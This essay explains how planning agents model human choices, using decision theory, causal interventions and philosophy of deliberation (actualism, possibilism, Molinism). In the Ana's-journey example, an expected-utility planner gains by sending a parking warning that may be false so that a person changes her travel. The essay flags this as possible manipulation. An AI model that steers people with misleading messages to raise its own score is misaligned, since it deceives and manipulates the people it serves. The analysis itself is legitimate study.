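# How planning agents should model human free choices

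## Three ways for a planner to represent a human choice

A planning agent is a person or machine that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks the best. Those results often depend on what other people will decide. A shop orders stock before its customers have chosen what to buy, and an assistant program books a seat for someone who may not travel. The agent can represent such a decision as given and unaffected by its actions, forecast it from evidence, or represent it as something its actions will change. The choice among these affects which plans the agent ranks highest and whether it has any reason to influence the people it deals with.

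A free choice, broadly, is a decision that a person makes for their own reasons. Philosophers disagree about what else freedom requires. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fixed it, provided that it came from the person's own desires and reasoning and nobody forced it. Libertarians about free will hold that a choice is free only if the person could have decided otherwise given exactly the same past. The question of how to model choices arises on either view. A compatibilist who thinks that earlier causes settled a commuter's decision still doesn't know those causes, and must work with probabilities. A libertarian can accept that people with suitcases mostly drive and that a warning about parking changes some minds, because some outcomes of a free choice can be likelier than others and a person can freely respond to a new reason.

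### World models and expected utility

To compare actions, an agent needs a world model, which represents how events, including people's decisions, follow from one another and from the agent's own actions. AI researchers also use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the model from the agent that uses it. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the agent selects the action that suits its objective, so one model can serve many objectives. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes how an agent plans with such a model. The agent starts from what it observes, uses the model to predict what would follow from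 a sequence of actions, and evaluates that predicted future before acting in the real world.

The evaluation needs a utility, a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each one by its probability given the action, and adds up the products. For an action A with possible outcomes o, the expected utility (or expected value) is

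EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella, the walk is worth 5 in any weather. Without it, the walk is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The weather is a "state", something outside the walker's control that affects how the action turns out. A planner can treat another person's decision as a state too, but people, unlike the weather, respond to what the planner does.

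### Observing and intervening

Someone who looks out of the window and sees open umbrellas should think rain is more likely. Handing out umbrellas to passers-by would also fill the street with them, but it would not change the weather. Observing a variable means learning its value while its usual causes stay in place, whereas intervening on it means setting its value by a process that overrides those causes.

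The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes the idea precise with the example of a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. To represent this, a modeller replaces the equation that ties the flame to the gas and the igniter with the flame's new value, and leaves the other equations alone. The change spreads to the flame's effects but not to its causes, so the meat cooks differently but the gas knob does not move. The encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that an intervention has "no essential connection with human action".

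Oh sets out the usual notation, in which P(y | x) is the probability of y for someone who sees x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone brings x about. A planner weighing its own actions needs the second, but past records may supply only the first. Suppose a travel app has sent parking warnings only on days of heavy traffic, when many people take the train anyway. The records will show many train journeys after warnings. A model that has only learned to continue those records will attribute the effect of the traffic to the warnings.

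### How well, and whether the agent's action counts

A choice is *exogenous* in an agent's model if the model treats it as unaffected by anything the agent does. It is *predictable* if the agent can use evidence to forecast it more accurately than its overall frequency alone would allow. It is *steerable* if the forecast changes with the agent's action, so the agent can select the action for that effect.

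The three terms concern two separate questions, which are how well the agent can forecast the choice and whether that forecast depends on the agent's own action. The choice is "exogenous" if the forecast does not depend on the agent's action and "steerable" if it does. Either kind may be easy or hard to predict. If a leaflet raises a voter's chance of turning out from 45% to 50%, the campaign has steered her choice a little but is still about as unsure as it was whether she will vote.

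Zhu formalizes the question about the agent's action. Let h be the history of what the agent has observed and done, and a the action it is now considering. An action-conditioned model estimates P(next observation | h, a), and an action-unconditioned model estimates P(next observation | h). The history may include past actions in both models, so they differ only in whether they condition on the current action. A model that doesn't condition on it averages over the actions in its training data, which limits its use for planning.

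Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, show how much an agent can learn about things it does not affect. They divide the state of the world into a controllable part c and an exogenous part x, and write the probability of the next state as a product:

P(next c, next x | c, x, a) = P(next c | c, x, a) × P(next x | x)

The last factor does not include the action a. One of their examples is a small investor, whose trades change the investor's own holdings but not the share price, even though the price results from many people's decisions. Because x unfolds the same way whatever the agent does, the agent can learn its pattern by watching, without experimenting. Over K rounds of H steps each, this reduces the leading term in the bound on reward lost through learning from about H²√(XCAK) to about H²√(XK), where X and C are the numbers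 of exogenous and controllable states and A is the number of actions. The result assumes that the agent already knows how the controllable part responds to its actions.

Customer demand is a simpler example of human choice. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon treat demand as exogenous and stock levels as under the agent's control. Next period's stock is current stock minus demand plus purchases, and never less than zero. The agent still has to anticipate demand from past sales. Because the researchers assume that the warehouse's orders don't affect what customers want, they can also test any new buying policy against old demand records. They say that this way of classifying variables holds "in the absence of pricing decisions". If the agent also set prices, the old records would no longer show what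 customers would have done. Whether a choice is exogenous therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the person choosing.

The word "exogenous" also has a related sense that can cause confusion. In the gas grill model, an exogenous variable is one whose value comes from outside the model. If a commuter's choice depends on her luggage and the model includes the luggage, her choice is not exogenous in that sense, but it is still exogenous with respect to an agent that can affect neither the luggage nor the choice.

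### Ana's journey

Ana will take the train or the car, and an agent has to decide whether to reserve her a seat. The agent's utilities are these:

| | Ana takes the train | Ana drives |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 |
| Do not reserve | 0 | 6 |

First, suppose the agent knows only that Ana takes the train on 40% of days, and represents her choice as a fixed 40% probability. Reserving has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and not reserving has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the agent reserves.

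Now suppose the agent can see whether Ana has luggage, as she does on 40% of days. She takes the train 10% of the time when she has luggage and 60% of the time when she doesn't. (The overall frequency is still 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 40%.) On luggage days the agent does best not to reserve, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. On other days it reserves, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The whole plan is worth 0.4 × 5.4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.76. Ana behaves as before, and the gain of 1.76 comes entirely from fitting the reservation to what she was going to do. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports.

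Finally, suppose the agent can send Ana a message saying that the car park may be full. Sending it subtracts 1 from the agent's score and raises Ana's chance of taking the train to 90%, with or without luggage. The agent sends the message and reserves, for an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

| What the agent can do | Value of its best plan |
|---|---|
| Use the overall frequency | 4 |
| See the luggage | 5.76 |
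| Forecast Ana perfectly, without messaging | 7.6 |
| Send the message | 8 |

The third row shows why the message would still be useful even if the agent had better forecasts. An agent that always knew what Ana was about to do would earn 10 on the 40% of days when she takes the train and 6 on the rest, or 7.6 on average. No forecast can do better, because Ana would still drive on most days. The message raises the average by turning driving days into train days. A capable planner can find this plan without any special wish to influence Ana. It compares the available actions by expected utility, as it did when it looked at the luggage, and sending the message has the highest. Causal influence diagrams, graphs of cause and effect that mark an agent's decisions and goals, make it possible to state in general when such a gain exists.

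The utilities belong to the agent. They leave out whether Ana preferred to drive and whether the car park was actually likely to be full, though both help determine whether the message is manipulation, meaning influence that is wrong because of how it works.

### Can a planner simply define steering away?

Leonard Savage's classic decision theory of 1954 has no steerable states. Its states are features of the world that the agent does not control, and one of its main axioms is reasonable only if their probabilities do not depend on the agent's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. Smoking affects how long the smoker lives, so Savage could not divide up the states by length of life. He would need other states, such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco. Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 does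 not need these substitutes because it lets the probabilities vary with the act.

Savage's remedy works for Ana too. If the message never puts her off the train, there are three kinds of day: on 40% she takes the train regardless, on 50% she takes it only if she gets the message, and on 10% she drives regardless. The agent's action does not alter these proportions, so Ana's disposition is exogenous. Yet sending the message every day is still worth 8, because her actual journey still depends on it. An agent that could tell the days apart would send the message only when it made a difference, and would earn 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.1. Redescribing Ana's choice this way therefore leaves the agent with a reason to steer her, and knowing her better makes steering more profitable.

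The agent has to estimate the size of the effect accurately. It can earn 5.76 by looking at the luggage, so sending the message every day is better only if it raises the chance of the train above about 68%. An agent that overestimates its influence will send messages that aren't worth sending.

### Forecasting rivals in a strategy game

Current AI systems seem prone to that error. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. The models read reports of a game among three to ten computer-run civilizations and forecast what would happen next. They also predicted what would happen if someone changed the game partway through, for instance by altering a civilization's treasury or aggressiveness. The researchers scored those predictions by continuing the game from a saved position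 with and without the change.

Skill at one task did not reliably carry over to the other. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but predicted its size poorly. On a scale where an exact prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. The models shifted their forecasts about as much for sham changes as for real ones. Li and colleagues attribute the negative scores to over-reaction.

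They then had a language-model agent play the game with forecasts and advice from other models. In short trials of 20 turns, advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the agent's score by an estimated 1.28 and 1.40 points compared with plans the agent reviewed by itself. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at plain forecasting. In one game, the agent had read a conditional chance of losing as a certainty. Advice from Claude Opus 5 corrected this and led the agent to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In longer trials, from turn 60 to turn 210, assisted agents scored higher on average, but the uncertainty intervals included zero. The rivals were all programs, so the results are at best indirect evidence about how well such an agent would forecast or steer people.

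## Predicting a choice and making one

In the example of Ana's journey, the planner has a probability for Ana taking the train but none for reserving the seat itself. Some philosophers think this must be so, because a person who is still deciding between two options cannot also hold a probability for choosing one of them. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Isaac Levi summarized it as "deliberation crowds out prediction" and answered his critics in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

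Rabinowicz, one of those critics, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). On the weak thesis, someone choosing among options gives none of them a probability of zero or one. A diner choosing between red and white wine may think red likely, but she can't be certain of it. On the strong thesis, she assigns no probability at all to ordering red. Levi words the weak thesis a little differently, because a probability of zero does not always mean that something is impossible. In his version, the diner must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning one consistent with everything she fully believes.

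Levi accepts both forms, but only for the person choosing, at the time of the choice. A friend at the table may put the chance of red at 70%, and the diner herself may do the same that afternoon, before she starts thinking about it.

### Bets on one's own act

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on a common way of measuring degrees of belief. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Their betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and many theorists take that rate to be the person's probability for rain.

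Spohn pointed out that inferring people's probabilities from their bets fails when they bet on their own acts. A diner might prefer white wine but switch to red for any net gain above 4. If a ticket costs 10 and pays 15 when she orders red, she gains 5, so she buys the ticket and orders red. If another ticket costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of price to prize is the same but she gains only 2, so she turns it down. Her decision depends on the gain, not on the ratio that should have revealed her probability.

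Levi reaches a similar result with an argument about betting. Suppose the diner prefers red, and someone offers her a ticket that pays a sum S if she orders it. She can now order either wine, with or without the ticket. Of these four options, buying the ticket and ordering red is the best at any price below S, and at a price of S she breaks even on the ticket. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order red, and by the weak thesis white is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that she has a probability for her order.

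Rabinowicz objects that Levi has priced the ticket and the order together, as a package. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be glad to accelerate and swerve, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, the full-price ticket is harmless only if the diner goes on to order red. Levi replies that a person who is free to choose the package cannot have this doubt. If the diner has to value the ticket by itself because she doesn't control what she will order, she isn't deliberating about her order.

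Rabinowicz concedes that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing among, because offering a bet gives them a new reason to act and so changes the probability it was meant to measure. But he takes this as evidence against identifying probabilities with betting rates. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, his confidence would drop sharply, and he imagines still being awake at five in the morning. He has his original confidence before anyone offers the bet, even though the offer would change it.

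Hájek also questions Levi's step from rationality to certainty. A rational diner may have some doubt about whether she will choose rationally. Even if she has none, she may not yet have worked out which wine it is rational to order. Until she has, both wines remain serious possibilities.

### Whether these probabilities have a use

Spohn's other, simpler argument is that the probability of an act does not appear in the formula for its expected utility. Reserving Ana's seat has the same expected utility whether the planner assigns a 10% or a 90% probability to reserving it. Levi allows that a person might have such probabilities, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

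Rabinowicz answers that a person needs some reason to give up a belief, even an idle one. The diner who thought that afternoon that she would probably order red gets no evidence against this by opening the menu. He also thinks these probabilities are useful, because they let people save effort by not thinking hard about options that look poor and that they are unlikely to take. And sometimes a person's leaning towards an act is evidence about the world. In a case known as Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two towns, and Death, who is good at predicting human choices, is waiting in one of them. The more the man leans towards one town, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other town looks. His probability for his own act keeps changing as he deliberates, and each change gives him a reason to reconsider.

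Hájek adds that the philosopher Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation in which an undecided person starts with a probability for each option, works out the expected utilities, raises the probability of every option that does better than the status quo, and repeats this until one option is close to certain. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn answers that a theory of the process of deliberation is entirely different from decision theory. That seems fair, but it reduces the strong thesis to a claim about what belongs in a formula, which is less than Spohn and Levi wanted to establish.

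The philosopher James Joyce goes further than either critic. According to Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), he thinks a person cannot reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she will decide. As an option comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has made her decision. Unlike most beliefs, these are self-fulfilling. Yet Joyce agrees with Levi that they give her no reason to act, and he says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." Liu and Price conclude that the two men differ mainly over words, since Joyce counts an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief, while Levi uses "prediction" only for what a person infers from evidence.

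### A narrower version

Hájek's other objection is that the thesis leaves gaps in a person's probabilities. If it is true, the diner's probability for red disappears when she starts to deliberate and returns when she has finished, although the usual rule is that people revise probabilities only in response to evidence. The gaps also extend to events the person isn't choosing. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He then can't have a probability for her worrying either, since it would fix the probability of his going.

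In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that gaps like these are ordinary. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", where a credence is a degree of belief.) They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% sure until lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it through. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and there is no new figure yet.

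This shows only that changing one's mind takes time. Liu and Price have a stronger argument, which they draw from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining usually considers whether it is raining, rather than inspecting her own mind. Similarly, a person who wonders what she is about to do normally answers by considering what to do. Liu and Price illustrate this with the owner of a bed and breakfast, who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question with a decision and the second with a forecast. Later, tired of his failed forecasts, the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today, but in that setting the second question just repeats the first.

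The narrower thesis is that someone deciding what to do cannot at the same time treat his act as something to forecast from evidence about himself. He may still remember an earlier forecast, and the owner may have a good one. This thesis holds up better against Hájek's objections than the strong thesis does, but it depends on understanding an agent as someone who takes responsibility for what they decide. Liu and Price admit that it is false on looser meanings of "agent" or "credence".

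It also allows planners to forecast their own later choices, as they often must. In Rabinowicz's example, player X can end a game at once, which gives each player 9. If X continues, player Y can either end the game, which gives each player 0, or return the move to X. X then chooses between 0 for each and 10 for each. Even if Y is sure to return the move, X should take the 9 at the start unless X is at least 90% likely to choose the 10 at the end.

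### Certain and impervious futures

A person can predict that she will do something and still have to decide whether to do it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, explains this by the different kinds of reasons that bear on predicting and deciding. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose looks for evidence, such as her opponent's form. If she asks whether to lose, she looks for reasons to lose, such as saving her strength. Either question can leave her expecting to lose, but evidence that she will lose, however strong, is not a decision to lose.

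Hieronymi tests this with an extreme case. A volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip in his brain that can control his thoughts. They tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them, so he predicts that he will walk. His prediction doesn't make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, the neuroscientists must make him decide to walk, and he will decide by thinking of reasons to walk.

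Hieronymi distinguishes certainty about an outcome from what she calls imperviousness. An outcome is impervious to someone if nothing they decide will affect it. She imagines a patient with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the patient can't change it and should plan around it. By contrast, a woman may be certain that she will marry her partner even though the marriage depends on her decision. It would be unreasonable for her to leave the decision unmade just because she already knows how it will turn out. Some philosophers have inferred that a person can't sensibly make a decision about something they already regard as certain, at least from the same point of view. Hieronymi thinks this inference confuses certainty with imperviousness.

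Hieronymi describes a case in which a person's certainty about her choice comes from someone else, to answer the objection that she is certain only because she has in effect already decided. A woman's close friend predicts that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and believes the prediction, but she has still not made up her mind. As she comes to see the reasons as her friend said she would, she does not have to forget the prediction, and may simply be impressed by how well her friend knows her.

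In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova compares two cases in which a would-be runner has a 30% chance of running a marathon. In one, this is because she keeps about 30% of her exercise resolutions. In the other, it is because the organisers allot places by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runner would be making a mistake if she thought about them in the same way, because it is up to her whether she keeps up her training but not whether she wins the lottery. Her record of keeping resolutions still matters to her plans, since it shows that she will need help to keep going.

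| | Depends on the person's decisions | Impervious to them |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Marrying one's partner | Dying one day |
| 30% likely | Keeping up marathon training | The genetic illness, winning the lottery |

A person's choice can be easy to forecast and still depend on what the planner does. Suppose that two parents are certain their young daughter will be at school tomorrow, because they are going to take her. They would be wrong to conclude that she will be there even if they stay in bed. The probability that she will be at school is close to 1, but the probability given that they stay in bed is close to 0. A planner makes the same mistake if it forecasts a person's choice once, assuming that the planner itself will act as usual, and then keeps that forecast fixed while it compares other actions.

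Imperviousness, like exogeneity, depends on whose influence we are considering. The result of the marathon lottery is impervious to the runner, but the organisers can influence it. Similarly, a voter's decision may be impervious to a stranger abroad but open to her sister's influence.

People can even treat their own future decisions as fixed, and Hieronymi doesn't think this is always an evasion. She discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do more harm. In both versions Pierre plans around a bad decision he expects to make, but Hieronymi objects only to the first, because there he tells the secret for the kind of reason he himself thinks is a poor one. It would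 be better still for Pierre to find a way to keep the secret, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

### Forecasting the other player

Levi and his critics agree that a person may assign probabilities to what other people will do. This doesn't settle where those probabilities should come from in a game, where each player's result depends on the others' choices.

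Game theorists have often answered by assuming that the players are rational, that they all know this, that they all know that they all know it, and so on. They then look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Rabinowicz notes that the assumption conflicts with the weak thesis, because a player who knows that she is rational and knows which moves are rational can be certain that she won't make any other move. He suggests that for most purposes it is enough if players believe that the others are rational and have no belief about whether they themselves are.

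In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Kadane and Larkey make the more radical proposal that a player should form probabilities for the other players' moves from whatever evidence there is and then maximise expected utility. Whether the others are rational is an empirical question, like what they want or believe, and no principle of rationality obliges a player to assume that they are. Players who follow this advice need not end up in an equilibrium. Levi's *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997) summarises the proposal.

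Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this throws away important information in games where the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought equilibrium theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be completely rational.

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, heads or tails. One player, the forecaster, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

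| Forecaster's payoff | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Forecaster shows tails | −1 | +1 |

If the opponent shows heads with probability p and the forecaster shows heads with probability q, independently of each other, the forecaster's expected payoff is

(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal chances, so p and q are both 0.5. The forecaster's expected payoff is 0 whenever q is 0.5, whatever the value of p. A player who randomises evenly therefore cannot lose on average, but cannot profit from an opponent's habits either.

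Suppose the forecaster has watched this opponent before and puts the probability of heads at 70%. Following Kadane and Larkey's advice, the forecaster shows heads, the best response to that forecast, and expects to win 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 a round. A forecaster who played the equilibrium strategy would give up that gain. But if the opponent foresees that the forecaster will show heads, the opponent shows tails and wins 1.

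By Harsanyi's argument, an opponent who is rational and expects a best response has no reason to favour heads, so forecasting heads at 70% means judging that this opponent is making a mistake or hasn't noticed that anyone is watching. Kadane and Larkey can accept that, because they treat whether the opponent has noticed as one more thing to estimate. Suppose there is a probability r that the opponent has worked out the plan and will show tails, and that otherwise the 70% forecast still holds. Showing heads is then worth 0.4 × (1 − r) − r, or 0.4 − 1.4r, which is positive only if r is below 2/7, about 29%.

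The forecaster can reduce the possible loss by mixing heads and tails, but this reduces the possible gain in the same proportion. Showing heads 75% of the time halves both, to a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.5. Whatever the mixture, the possible loss is two and a half times the possible gain. We can't tell from the past record of heads whether that is a good bet, because it depends on how likely the opponent is to anticipate the forecaster's move.

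## Facts about what a person would freely do

In matching pennies, the forecaster had only a probability for how the opponent would respond. Many philosophers think there are also facts about what a particular person would freely do in particular circumstances, whether or not anyone knows them. They call a statement of such a fact a counterfactual of freedom. An example is "If Ana got the message about parking, she would freely take the train." A planner who knew such statements would have good reason to use them, but it is less clear whether a planner may simply take them as given, especially when they are about the planner's own choices.

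### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from a 1978 essay by the philosopher Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is asked to comment on a paper that a graduate student will soon present as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no offer at all. Procrastinate is able to write them, but if she agreed, she would freely put off the work and never do it.

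The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main views of what she should do. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each act she could perform now. Agreeing would lead to no offer and declining would lead to a second-rate one, so they think she ought to decline. Possibilists look for the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life, and think she ought to perform every act in it. That series starts with agreeing, so they think she ought to agree. Both sides accept that she can write the comments, but they disagree about whether her future failure to write them counts as part of her situation.

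The best argument for actualism is that sensible people plan around their own predicted choices all the time. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight should arrange a taxi. Someone afraid of flying who would not board the plane should not buy a ticket, even though she is able to board. Ignoring such predictions can be disastrous. If the student would die without a job offer, possibilism still implies that Procrastinate should agree, even though the student would die if Procrastinate agreed.

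Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has two obligations. She ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she won't write them, she ought to decline. This makes the view less harsh but concedes much of what actualists wanted, because if Procrastinate knows she won't write the comments, she will find the second obligation more useful.

The best argument for possibilism is that only her own choices would stop Procrastinate from helping. If a bad habit could cancel her obligation to help, people could escape their duties by being disposed to neglect them. This becomes appalling at higher stakes, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a murderer who is able to refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow, but who will freely kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today.

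The actualists Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to keep both verdicts by tying each "ought" to a set of options. If the options are just agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If they are the longer courses of action open to her, she ought to agree and write the comments. So she ought to agree and write, even though she ought not to agree.

Baker objects, in *Knowing Yourself—and Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, with the example of Bob, a tennis player who has just lost a match. If Bob goes to shake his opponent's hand, he will freely choose to punch him. One guru tells Bob to walk away, and another tells him to shake hands without violence. According to Jackson and Pargetter, the gurus don't disagree, because each is choosing from a different set of options. But they certainly seem to disagree, and Bob still needs to know which to follow.

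Baker thinks that actualists and possibilists refute each other so easily because ordinary morality contains both their ideas. The fact that Bob will punch his opponent is a decisive reason to keep away from him. Yet it is hard to believe that Bob's rudeness becomes justified because he is also violent. Baker's preferred solution is to treat self-control as an imperfect skill. Bob is free to try to keep his temper but can't guarantee that he will succeed, so shaking hands is risky. Baker admits that this changes the ordinary idea of freedom, on which Bob was simply free not to throw the punch.

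### Securitism and probabilism

Securitists hold that a person may take her future failings as given only if no intention she could form now would prevent them. If Procrastinate would write the comments if she resolved today to do so, she ought to agree and make that resolution, but she ought to decline if she would put off the work whatever she resolved today.

Smith moved to a view of this kind after considering a driver in a tunnel behind a slow truck. The driver is going to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. Given that she is going to change lanes, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Given that she isn't going to accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck. She controls her speed and her steering at the same time, so she shouldn't take either as given when she decides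 about the other.

Securitism has more trouble with failings that a person can't prevent now but will be able to prevent later. In an example based on one by Jacob Ross, kidnappers are going to corrupt Sally's character. Whatever she intends today, she will kill someone in five years, and the best she can secure now is that she kills one person rather than two. On Douglas Portmore's version of securitism, her best plan today therefore includes killing one person. When the time comes, she will be able to refrain, and the killing will then be wrong on the same theory. Ross's version avoids this reversal by holding fixed, at each moment, only what is not up to her at that moment. A securitist may answer that this is too close to possibilism, since securitism was meant to treat a future that a person can't secure like someone else's future acts.

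Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, propose two kinds of "ought", one moral and one practical. In their example, Brandi could go to a friend's concert and be supportive, but if she went, the mediocre music would irritate her and she would hurt her friend's feelings. They conclude that she morally ought to go but practically ought to stay away. Staying away would limit the harm her faults do, but it wouldn't excuse them.

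*Probabilism* (2023) rejects these views' usual assumption that there are facts about what people would freely do in the future. On this account, a free act settles a question that was open until the person acted. If it were already true that Procrastinate would not write the comments, the question would be settled before she acted, and she would not be free. Beforehand, it can only be true that she has some probability of writing them, above 0 and below 1. She should therefore choose the next act with the highest expected value.

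In the paper's main example, Stella has to give Bob two injections. Together they cure him, but the first alone kills him. If Stella gives the first, there is a 10% chance she will give the second.

| | Both injections | Only the first | Neither | Expected value of starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob would survive untreated | +10 | −10,000 | 0 | −8,999 |
| Bob would die tomorrow untreated | +10 | −10,000 | −9,999 | −8,999 |

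The last column is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10,000. Stella should leave Bob alone in the first case and start the treatment in the second, as most people would say. Actualism and possibilism each give a single answer for both cases. Because the stakes differ, Stella should start in the first case only if her chance of finishing is above about 99.9%, while in the second a chance of one in 10,000 is enough.

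The argument that there are no facts of this kind needs strong assumptions, including that determinism is false and that the future does not yet exist. Stella's calculation doesn't depend on these assumptions, because someone who believes there is a fact about what she would do, but doesn't know it, can calculate in the same way. The calculation doesn't fully answer the possibilist, though, because in the first case Stella is able to give both injections, and her own likely negligence still releases her from having to try.

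### When the failing is someone else's

Much of this dispute disappears when the planner and the person who will fail are different people. Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether she should agree, and he knows that she won't write the comments whatever he says. An actualist thinks he should tell her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman agrees, because the friend ought to do the best he can, and he can't write the comments for her. Feldman accepts the odd result that the friend ought to give advice that is false according to possibilism. He compares this to dealing with a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

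Procrastinate seems to be evading responsibility when she treats her own procrastination as a fixed fact, but her friend is just being realistic when he treats it that way. Baker knows that his wife will say no if he suggests going out to eat tonight, and he still regards her as free to say yes. He argues that free people could not deal with one another rationally without such predictions.

Even so, the friend may take as given only what he can't change, which is how Procrastinate would respond to each thing he might do. If she would write the comments after a weekly reminder, he should compare reminding her with advising her to decline.

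### Molina's account of a planner who knows every such fact

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, wanted to explain how God could direct all of history while people kept their freedom in the libertarian sense. He described God as a planner who knows how every possible person would respond to everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* describes three kinds of divine knowledge, which are ordered logically rather than in time because each kind depends on the ones before it.

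Natural knowledge comes first and covers everything that is necessarily true, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and everything that is possible. Middle knowledge comes next and covers what each free creature would do in any circumstances. These truths could have been different, but God does not decide them. God uses both kinds of knowledge to decide whom to create and in what circumstances. Free knowledge follows from that decision and covers what actually exists and happens.

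In *Molinism*, Climenhaga and Rubio (2021) discuss the example of Eve, who sins in Genesis when a serpent tempts her. God could have had a toad tempt her instead. Suppose that in each of three possible situations Eve can eat the forbidden fruit, refuse it or call Adam for advice, and that the following conditionals are true.

| Who tempts Eve | What she would freely do |
|---|---|
| A serpent | Eat |
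| A toad | Refuse |
| A crow | Refuse |

God can't change the facts in the table. If a serpent tempts Eve, she will eat, and making her refuse would take away her freedom. But God can choose which row becomes actual, and so whether Eve freely eats or freely refuses. Philosophers say God "weakly actualizes" her refusal by putting her in circumstances where she will freely refuse.

God cannot bring about every possible free choice. Eve could call Adam, but she would not do so in any row. She could also freely refuse the serpent, but God cannot get her to do so. *Modest Molinism* (Bergmann 2024) therefore uses a limited definition of God's full control over free acts, on which God can bring about any free act that some creature would perform in some circumstances, and no other free acts ever occur. How much control this gives God depends on which conditionals are true. If Eve would eat no matter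 who tempted her, God could get her to refuse only in some situation other than these three.

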